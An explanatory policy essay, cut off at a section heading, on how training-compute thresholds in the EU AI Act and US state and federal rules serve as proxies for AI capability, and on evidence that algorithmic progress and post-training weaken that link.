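# Compute Thresholds and AI Capability: Why Measurable Inputs Can Mislead Regulators

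## What is a compute threshold, and why do laws and draft treaties use one?

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power above which a legal duty or ban applies to an AI model or the company that trains it. The threshold usually applies to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. The operations are counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation on numbers with decimals. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. Laws in California, New York and Illinois use a threshold ten times higher.

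Lawmakers worry about capability, meaning what an AI system can do when used well, including with tools and time to reason. A model that could talk an amateur through making a pathogen would deserve attention regardless of how much computation went into it. But a company needs to know, preferably in advance, whether a statute applies to it, and it could not tell that from the words "dangerously capable". So drafters use a proxy, something measured in place of what they care about. Crossing a threshold on that proxy is the trigger, the fact that brings the obligation into force. Other facts can also be triggers. For example, a treaty binds a state once the state has joined, regardless of what its AI systems can do.

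People often confuse FLOP, a total number of operations, with FLOP/s, the number a machine performs each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a 2025 article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; the rate would be the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that pace, ten thousand A100s would need about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP.

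Some rules do use the rate of computation. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that a 2023 US executive order required owners to report computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster, running at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. Owners had to report it even if nobody had trained anything on it.

### Estimating training compute

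For the language models that most of these laws have in view, a rule of thumb gives the total:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters in use, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction about a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more. The rule ignores some smaller terms but is close enough for most purposes.

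DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a good example because the company published both numbers. The model has 671 billion parameters, but its design switches on only 37 billion of them for any given token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives

C = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

or about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American ones. The phrase "in use" matters a good deal here. Someone who put all 671 billion parameters into the formula would get about 6 × 10^25 and conclude, wrongly, that the model had crossed the EU line six times over.

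The formula covers only the main training run. Developers then do post-training, which includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning. The EU and all three American states count the compute used for post-training, but some of the strongest advocates of thresholds disagree. Heim and Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, recommend leaving it out. They point out that research linking compute to performance has measured the main run, and that downstream developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. They also found that fine-tuning usually added only around 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. These figures date from 2024, and the argument weakens as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning.

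Heim and Koessler also concede that there is no standard way to measure compute. They think this hardly matters, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year and the differences between methods are small by comparison. They are surely right about companies far above or below the threshold, but a company near it has more reason to care which operations count.

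### What a trigger has to do

A trigger that stands in for capability has to meet four tests. Models above the threshold should be more capable than those below it. Developers should know before training starts which side their model will fall on. Outsiders should be able to check the figure. Finally, it should be hard to change the measurement without also changing capability. This last test matters because of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

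The case for using compute to track risk rests on a chain of correlations that Heim and Koessler set out. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts data. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. These correlations are all loose. Some abilities appear to jump as loss falls smoothly, and on a few tasks larger models have done worse. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals or power companies can withstand an attack. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but still call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

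Compute is much easier to know in advance than capability. A company about to rent or buy tens of thousands of chips has planned the training run in detail and can say how large it will be, whereas a capability test can't be run until there is a model to test. This matters for any duty that should apply during training, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft. California's law makes use of this advance knowledge by defining "frontier developer" to include a person who has begun training and "intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. The text is reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

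Outsiders could check a developer's compute figure if someone built a system to do it, but their ability to check it now is more doubtful than advocates sometimes suggest. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer used and for how long, because they bill for it, and they can confirm a total without seeing the customer's data or the design of the model. These records do not cover a company that trains in its own data centre. Ansari reviewed the EU, US and UK regimes in April 2026 and found that all three rely on compute figures that developers report about themselves. None had an independent technical means of confirming that a figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

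Heim and Koessler argue that compute is also harder to manipulate than test scores. A developer who wants to stay under a limit on test scores can train a model to do badly on the test while keeping the underlying skill. But with a given design and training method, they argue, a developer who uses less compute gets a less capable model. The qualification matters because methods improve, and the same capability then needs less compute. Heim and Koessler regard this as natural progress, not evasion.

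California's legislature listed much the same criteria in SB 53, which requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether outside parties can verify it. It must also keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models at the actual frontier, but none of the listed criteria concerns manipulation.

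### The thresholds now in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, contained the first compute thresholds to take effect anywhere. It set one at 10^26 operations for models in general and another at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025 (Pistillo et al.). By then the EU had adopted its AI Act, under which a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

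American states followed with laws that closely resemble each other. Law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template that began in California and spread to New York and Illinois. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat California's nearly word for word. All three laws count the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

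| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | What else the law requires | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force since August 2024; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks; model evaluations; assessment and mitigation of systemic risks; reports of serious incidents; cybersecurity | Heim and Koessler |
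| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | Revoked January 2025 | Reports to the government on training plans, on the security of model parameters and on the results of adversarial tests | Heim and Koessler |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Signed September 2025; in force since January 2026 | All frontier developers: a transparency report with each new model, and critical safety incidents reported within 15 days. With revenue above $500 million: a published safety framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | AGORA |
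| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Signed December 2025; amended March 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Largely as in California, with the same revenue test, but incidents reported within 72 hours and a disclosure statement that large developers file with the state | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Signed July 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Largely as in New York, with the same revenue test; for large developers, a safety framework and a yearly independent audit from January 1, 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |

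In the three states, compute alone triggers only the lighter duties. The heavier ones fall on a "large frontier developer", which must have both a model above 10^26 and more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliates. New York's original act defined large developers by compute, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment replaced that test with California's revenue figure. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The governor signed it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the revenue test, a start-up with rich investors and few customers could train a model well past 10^26 and owe the state little more than a transparency report and notice of incidents.

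Illinois went furthest on enforcement. It is the only one of the three states that requires outside audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out.

These laws cover only a handful of models for now, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, another 2026 briefing, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold therefore covers more companies each year, even if legislators don't amend the statute.

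The EU rule is more flexible than a fixed cutoff. A model above 10^25 is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider can argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as the quality of its training data and the number of its users. It can change the threshold itself, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition to the legislature. As of April 2026, Ansari still gave the EU threshold as 10^25 and mentioned a recommendation from other researchers to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically.

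### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler observe that developers release a great many models, very few of which could contribute to a catastrophe. Identifying those few takes expert testers, time and access to the models. Testing every model this way would waste most of that effort, but waiting for proof of danger would mean acting too late. Regulators therefore need an initial filter that is easy to apply, works early and rarely misses the models that matter most, and compute provides one.

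Developers above the threshold then notify the regulator and test their models for dangerous capabilities, and the safeguards required depend on the results. Heim and Koessler allow some precautions, such as protecting the model's parameters, to be based on compute alone, provided the developer can drop them if testing shows they were unnecessary. In general, the more burdensome or difficult to reverse a requirement is, the more closely the measure that triggers it should track the risk.

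They point out that regulators in other fields already use thresholds this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether contaminants exceed a set concentration, and investigates in depth only if they do. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users. Officials use that number to decide which platforms to examine, and crossing it doesn't in itself make a platform harmful.

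Compute thresholds are also attractive because the cost of training rises with compute. At 2024 rental prices, Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a 10^25 run would cost about $7 million, and for a 10^26 run about $70 million. These figures are optimistic and cover only the final run, leaving out staff and failed experiments. Even so, a company that can pay for a run above the threshold can usually afford to write a report. Academic groups and most small companies stay far below the threshold.

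Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 essay in an AI policy newsletter, argues that regulators need a compute threshold to decide which models to examine for actual risks. It responds to Governor Gavin Newsom of California, who had just vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill with a 10^26 threshold, and had asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations rather than a system's actual risks. According to the essay, regulators without a threshold would have to examine every model, which would ruin start-ups and entrench the largest firms. With a threshold, compute determines which models are tested, and any restrictions depend on the test results. If a generation of models turns out to be harmless, regulators can raise the threshold and test the next one.

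A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but changed the duties attached to it. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and the announcement from the Governor of California (2025) lists transparency first when describing what the law does. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Under Heim and Koessler's principle, disclosure is about as heavy a duty as a crude proxy such as compute can justify.

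The Institute for Law & AI's paper reaches the same conclusion through a more legal argument. Pistillo and colleagues describe a threshold as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny, and insist that it come with a mechanism for updating. They also see uses for compute where no statute mentions it. A court in a negligence case might treat a very large training run as evidence that the developer could have foreseen harm, and an agency might use compute as one indicator when assessing a threat to national security. Lennart Heim is an author of both papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

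Critics such as the computer scientist Sara Hooker reply that any fixed number will soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that thresholds need updating, but they show that it is unclear whether to raise or lower them. Better methods let smaller training runs reach a given capability, which argues for a lower threshold. But they also let more developers, including poorer ones, reach that capability, so a lower threshold would impose paperwork on start-ups and universities, which argues for a higher one. A regulator using the threshold as a filter can adjust it every year or so and accept that it will always be somewhat wrong. I don't expect this to satisfy the critics, but their objection is a stronger argument for updating the number than for abandoning it.

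### Filters and ceilings

A filter can tolerate mistakes because each one has limited consequences. If a harmless model lands above the threshold, its developer does some paperwork and runs some tests, and in the EU can then ask for the model to be removed from the category. If a dangerous model lands below the threshold, it misses a review it should have had. That could be serious, but criminal and liability law still apply, and the European Commission can still designate the model on other grounds.

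Several draft treaties on advanced AI set a compute ceiling, a limit on training compute that the parties (the states that have joined) agree not to exceed. Whether a state may train a model depends only on the amount of compute used, not on any evaluation of the model. The treaty would therefore prohibit a harmless model above the ceiling, while a state could comply and still train a dangerous model below it, the kind of model the other parties joined to prevent.

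A hypothetical treaty might ban training runs above 10^25 FLOP because its drafters believe that a dangerous capability begins there. If a laboratory then reached the same capability with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the total for DeepSeek-V3, it would not have violated the treaty. The other parties could try to renegotiate, but only after the model existed.

States also have a stronger incentive to get under a ceiling than companies have to get under a filter. A company that does so avoids a report and a round of tests, whereas a state gains a capability that its rivals have given up, so it will put far more effort into finding a way. Goodhart's law therefore applies to both, but much more strongly to the ceiling. Heim and Koessler's distinction between natural progress and evasion is also no longer reassuring here, because the treaty fails in the same way whether the laboratory was trying to get around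 the limit or just doing good research.

Heim and Koessler make an exception to their rule about light duties. They suggest that heavier requirements can be based on compute alone if the threshold is so high that it affects only a few rich companies. Their example is requiring large cloud providers to check who their customers are. This exception addresses the burden on developers, but not the risk from dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

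Drafters can instead set the ceiling well below the point where they expect danger. This allows time before better methods could make training runs under the ceiling dangerous, but the drawbacks grow quickly as the ceiling is lowered. On Heim and Koessler's 2024 figures, a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $700,000 in computing, which is within reach of many companies and some universities. A ceiling there would forbid a great deal of harmless work and give inspectors many more places to watch.

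## How well does training compute predict what a model can do?

People often confuse two questions about compute and capability. The first is whether compute ranks models correctly at a given moment, so that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP this month is likely to be more capable than one trained with 10^25. The second is whether a fixed amount of compute yields about the same capability over time, so that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2028 is about as capable as one trained with 10^26 in 2026. A regulator who uses a threshold as a filter mostly needs the ranking to hold, because officials can change the threshold later. A treaty with a compute ceiling needs both to hold. The evidence suggests that compute ranks models only roughly, and only when their totals are far apart, and that no fixed amount of compute yields the same capability for long.

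### What a scaling law predicts

The best-known scaling law gives a model's loss from its size and the amount of data it trained on:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published it in 2022, and people call it the Chinchilla formula after a model the team trained. N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L is the average loss per token, which researchers calculate by running the model on text outside its training data, recording the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averaging −ln p. A loss of zero would require giving every correct token a probability of 1, which no model can do because text is partly unpredictable. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and the dataset. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from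 limited data. Researchers find the constants by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results.

The two extra terms shrink slowly as compute grows. If a developer divides compute sensibly between parameters and data, the removable part of the loss, L − E, falls as a small power of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured a power of 0.093 in experiments at MIT. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the removable loss by about a fifth (10^−0.093 ≈ 0.81). Hoffmann's team, using different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens, found a power of 0.154, which gives a cut of 30%. These returns are small but regular enough to guide spending, because a developer can fit the curve on cheap runs and forecast the loss of an expensive one before paying for it.

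Compute itself doesn't appear in the formula. C = 6ND fixes the product of N and D but not how a developer divides compute between parameters and data, and that division affects the loss. An earlier scaling law, from 2020, led developers to build models with too many parameters for the data they had. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calculates that switching to the Chinchilla balance cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time. So two developers could report the same total to a regulator even though one could have matched the other's model with as little as a quarter of the compute.

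A bigger difficulty is that lawmakers care about specific abilities, such as whether a model can find a flaw in a bank's software, and very few of the tokens used to calculate average loss on text have anything to do with that. Scores on particular tests also follow a different curve from average loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale by assuming that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve, which stays close to zero while the model is too weak, then climbs steeply, then levels off. On such a curve, steady improvement in the model can look like a sudden jump on the test.

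A single score for general capability predicted models' test results fairly well on average, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding test, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Even a perfect measure of general capability would therefore leave some doubt about a particular skill, and training compute is far from a perfect measure.

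In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic's chief scientist replied with a similar curve. Developers used to keep these figures secret. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, the main training run on text. But loss does not reflect the effects of the reinforcement learning that follows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark about OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Harm is even harder to predict because it also depends on things outside the model.

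### How fast do methods improve?

A given number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year because researchers find better methods, a trend called algorithmic progress. An early measurement used AlexNet, a network that set the record in image recognition in 2012. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained later open-source models and found that by 2019 a developer could match AlexNet with one forty-fourth of the compute.

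For language models the standard estimate is still the 2024 one by Ho and colleagues. They gathered results from about 200 papers, tested 25 models themselves, and ended up with 231 models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the size, the amount of data, the date and the loss on one of three standard collections of text. Then they fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which the calendar does some of the work:

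N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the model's publication year, Y₀ is a reference year, and g is the rate at which better methods make parameters more effective. The equation adjusts D in the same way, with its own rate. A model with a billion parameters in 2022 might therefore perform like a much larger model from 2016. Because C = 6ND, the two rates add up to the rate at which compute becomes more effective. The team tried about 90 versions of the equation and kept one that was especially good at predicting results not used to fit it. In that version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months.

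Models with newer methods also tended to be bigger, so the equation has trouble separating the effect of the methods from the effect of compute, and more data of the same kind would not easily fix this. Gundlach and colleagues cite a later analysis in which Whitfill argues that correcting for this overlap might cut the total estimated progress about tenfold. Over eleven years, that would lower the annual gain from nearly threefold to about twofold. The estimate also covers only pre-training up to 2023.

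Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements one at a time from a small modern model, rather than comparing published models, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from LSTMs (the networks that many language models used before 2017) to transformers (the design that replaced them), reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements overlap. Even with generous allowances from the literature for things the team couldn't test, such as better data, the total gain at small scale was less than a factor of 100, compared with the 22,000 implied by the 2024 study.

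Most of the gap seems to come from scale. The team trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and found that LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, they estimated that the switch to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla balance cut it by another factor of 3.7. Those two changes made up 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

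This conclusion depends on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the fitted curves start at 10^16 FLOP, about a millionth of the compute that the conclusion concerns. The researchers say that small errors in the slope of the LSTM curve could change the multipliers considerably. They did not compare datasets, and their study stops in 2023.

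If they are right, though, the "rate of algorithmic progress" depends on which older method is used as the baseline. Their best illustration uses mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, which switch on only some of their parameters for each token. Compared with an ordinary transformer, this design is twice as compute-efficient at every size, so a series of ever-larger models built this way shows no progress after the first. Compared with an LSTM, the same series improves by 63% a year, even though the models have only become bigger, because LSTMs waste more compute at larger sizes.

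If the gains from better methods grow with scale, a high compute threshold becomes outdated faster than a low one. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods produced only about a twentyfold gain over a decade, less than the gain from better chips. A treaty with a low ceiling might therefore remain useful for longer than the usual halving time suggests. It might also slow the discovery of new methods, because the benefits of some methods appear only in large training runs.

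Others disagree about how strong this evidence is. The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as settled that the gains from better methods depend on scale, and considers an extreme case in which those methods add nothing until a developer has enough compute to exploit them. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) regards this dependence as an open possibility. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found no bottleneck to faster AI research in sight, which Davidson counts as evidence against the dependence. Davidson's caution seems more justified, given how small the experiments were.

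Most newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. The 2025 benchmark study by Ho and colleagues, which uses test scores instead of loss, found a faster rate than earlier work but one broadly consistent with it. At the high end, the LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the compute needed to match an existing capability may fall sixtyfold in a year. A commenter objects that the post's results span a very wide range and change a lot with choices that shouldn't matter much. This is a good objection, and the figure is best treated as an upper extreme.

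Progress also appears to have sped up after the period these studies cover. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of many tests began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis of OpenAI's figures, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

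That doesn't mean methods are improving seven times as fast, since a developer can also lower loss by paying for a bigger run. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research and a lot of unused compute at once. The philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the bend might be an artifact of how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but points out that, by OpenAI's account, the test data was small. OpenAI took that data from its own code, so the figures may not reflect progress on other kinds of text.

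### How far does a fixed number drift?

The drift is easy to calculate once someone picks a rate. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every h months, then after t months it is

C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t/h)

With h = 8 and t = 24, the compute requirement has halved three times, so a capability that took 10^26 FLOP now takes 10^26 / 8, or 1.25 × 10^25. A law that still has its threshold at 10^26 no longer covers a new model with the capability its drafters had in mind, unless the developer uses at least eight times the compute it needs.

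Other rates give very different results. The last column of the table shows how long it takes before 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, is enough to train a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP at the start.

| Basis for the rate | Halving time | Needed after two years, starting from 10^26 | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end of the range | 14 months | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3 years 10 months |
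| Gundlach and colleagues, 2.1-fold a year | 11 months | 2.3 × 10^25 | 3 years 1 month |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 8 months | 1.25 × 10^25 | 2 years 3 months |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end of the range | 5 months | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1 year 5 months |
| *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | 2 months | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The 10^26 FLOP threshold dates from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, a little over three years ago. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8 months, a developer could now achieve with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP what would have taken 10^26 then. That is close to the total used to train DeepSeek-V3. The 2024 study's confidence interval gives a range of 6 × 10^23 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. These estimates assume that the rate measured up to 2023 has continued, and they exclude any gains from reasoning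 training and other work after pre-training.

Lawmakers could account for the drift by writing scheduled cuts to the threshold into the law. To keep pace with an 8-month halving time, they would have to cut it by about 65% a year. But the uncertainty in the halving time compounds, so after two years the fast and slow ends of the 2024 estimate imply thresholds that differ by a factor of more than eight. That is nearly as large as the difference between the American thresholds and the European one.

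Progress may not be smooth either. Gundlach and colleagues found that a couple of big changes, separated by long stretches of small ones, accounted for nearly all the gains they could explain. A threshold might therefore remain a useful indicator of capability for several years, then lose most of its usefulness within a single year. This would be a problem for anyone who schedules updates to the threshold based on the average rate of progress.

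Better methods lower the compute that a given capability requires, but developers also keep using more compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. Combined with a 2.8-fold annual gain from methods, this means that effective compute grows more than elevenfold a year. Compute itself accounts for somewhat more than half of that growth on a logarithmic scale, which agrees with the 2024 study's finding that compute contributed more than methods did. Because compute and methods are both advancing, a regulator can see more and more models cross a fixed compute threshold even as the threshold becomes useless as a guide to what models below it can do.

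### What have developers disclosed?

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, adds that some had taken considerably less. According to McCandlish, outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute, and many of the recent gains came from better algorithms and not simply from more compute. He described the models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP as "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", according to a commenter who quotes him in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion.

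This was unusually direct evidence, because laboratories normally keep these totals secret. Anthropic had given one earlier hint in early 2025, when it told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic also said that future models would be much bigger. Mollick reported this in a note that the programmer Simon Willison reposted. The training cost is plausible given Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million in computing for a 10^26 run.

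McCandlish gives no total for any model and says only that "most" fell below the line, not which ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. If so, the strongest Claude models might still be the ones with the most compute.

McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training, but did not explain how Anthropic counts compute. The company may or may not include the compute it spent on a larger model from which a smaller one learned. A FLOP total is also less informative without the numerical precision the developer used, because a plain count treats 8-bit and 16-bit operations alike, even though chips can perform many more 8-bit operations per second.

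No outsider has checked the figure, and a laboratory has some interest in looking efficient, but there is no particular reason to doubt it. McCandlish gave it while arguing for a lower legal threshold that would cover more of Anthropic's models, and conceded that publishing it hurt Anthropic competitively.

For other developers, the public mostly has to rely on estimates. The best-known come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. When a company publishes its model's parameter and token counts, anyone can apply C = 6ND. Otherwise, Epoch's researchers work backwards from test scores and guesses about the company's chips. They estimated that Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, while SemiAnalysis estimated 7 × 10^25. Differences of that size are normal and probably tolerable, but estimates can miss by much more. Nesov had guessed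 that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations at low precision, and after the disclosure concluded that some of them had probably taken less than 10^26.

Epoch's researchers concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which it had released earlier that year. Yet GPT-5 was clearly the better model. On the scale in the benchmark study by Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 at its high setting scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap equal to about a year of progress at the frontier.

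OpenAI's loss figures fit this account. As Mowshowitz reads them, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except in the larger GPT-4.5. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a lower score on a capability index (137 against 149). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares o3 with GPT-4o, which had about the same loss but scored only 127, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

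### Does compute still pick out the strongest models?

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) is the best-known case against compute thresholds, and it predates most of this evidence. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing rapidly, and that policymakers overestimate anyone's ability to predict which abilities will emerge at which scale. She notes that no model then in use met the criteria in Biden's executive order, and infers that the threshold reflected only a belief that future levels of compute would bring new dangers, not any harm that officials had observed. She concludes that thresholds as governments had written them were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

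The usual reply is that a filter only has to pick out the models worth examining. Writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI take this view in an essay that is otherwise quite critical of compute as a measure. They expect frontier capabilities to keep arising where compute spending is highest. They add in a footnote that if better pre-training methods were the only problem, policymakers could deal with it by updating the threshold from time to time. They are more worried that developers now have so many other ways to improve a model.

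Training compute ranks models reliably when the differences in compute are large. The models in the 2024 study spanned more than eight orders of magnitude of compute, and an equation containing only model size, training data, date and the choice of test explained about 91% of the variation in loss among models not used to fit it. A model trained with a thousand times more compute than another from the same year will almost certainly be more capable. There is no need to test a student's model trained with 10^20 FLOP for the ability to design a pathogen from scratch.

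Training compute doesn't reliably rank models that are within about a factor of ten of each other. How developers divide compute between parameters and data can alone account for a factor of two to four. A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* reports that DeepMind's Gopher models, from 2021, matched the scores of two families of 2023 models on a test of common sense while using about a tenth of the compute. The commenter could find no method in the Gopher paper that would explain the difference. This is only one test, and the commenter used an AI model to write most of the comparison, but GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 show the same problem at the frontier. The models that regulators most need to tell apart are often within a factor of ten of each other, and so are the European and American thresholds.

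Later evidence supports Hooker's point about prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic can forecast loss, but loss did not predict that o3 would beat GPT-4.5. In 2024, defenders of the executive order could fairly answer the observation that no model met its criteria by saying that the order was meant for future models, which would soon reach the threshold. Some presumably have, but Anthropic has also advanced the frontier with models below the threshold, a possibility that a forward-looking threshold was supposed to rule out.

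The evidence does not fully support the conclusion that thresholds are likely to fail, at least for filters. A filter at 10^25 would have caught Gemini Ultra by Epoch's estimate and, on Anthropic's figures, might catch many of the Claude models that a filter at 10^26 misses. It would still need regular revision, and officials would need another way to notice a strong model below it, which are reasons to treat the number as provisional. Hooker's argument is much harder to answer for a treaty ceiling, where the number is the whole rule and every party has to agree to change it.

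The claim that the strongest models come from the largest compute budgets is also ambiguous, because a budget can mean all of a company's compute or only the compute used for one model. The claim may well be true of companies. McCandlish still calls compute an essential foundation of AI research, since a laboratory needs it for the experiments that produce better methods, and Gundlach and colleagues expect those methods to favour whoever can run them at scale. A company can therefore have one of the largest compute budgets in the world and still build a frontier model with less than 10^26 FLOP. Compute thresholds count only the operations that went into the model, and leave out the thousands of experiments that reduced the compute it needed.

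## What makes a model more capable without adding to the compute that is counted?

When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90–99% of the compute that went into a language model, according to a 2025 essay by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI on how development has since changed. A threshold on training compute was therefore effectively a threshold on pre-training. Developers now also improve models through reasoning training, reward models, synthetic data, distillation, longer thinking time and tools, and legal definitions count only some of the compute involved. Developers adopted these methods because they make models better or cheaper to run, and would have done so even without compute thresholds in law.

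### From pre-training to reasoning

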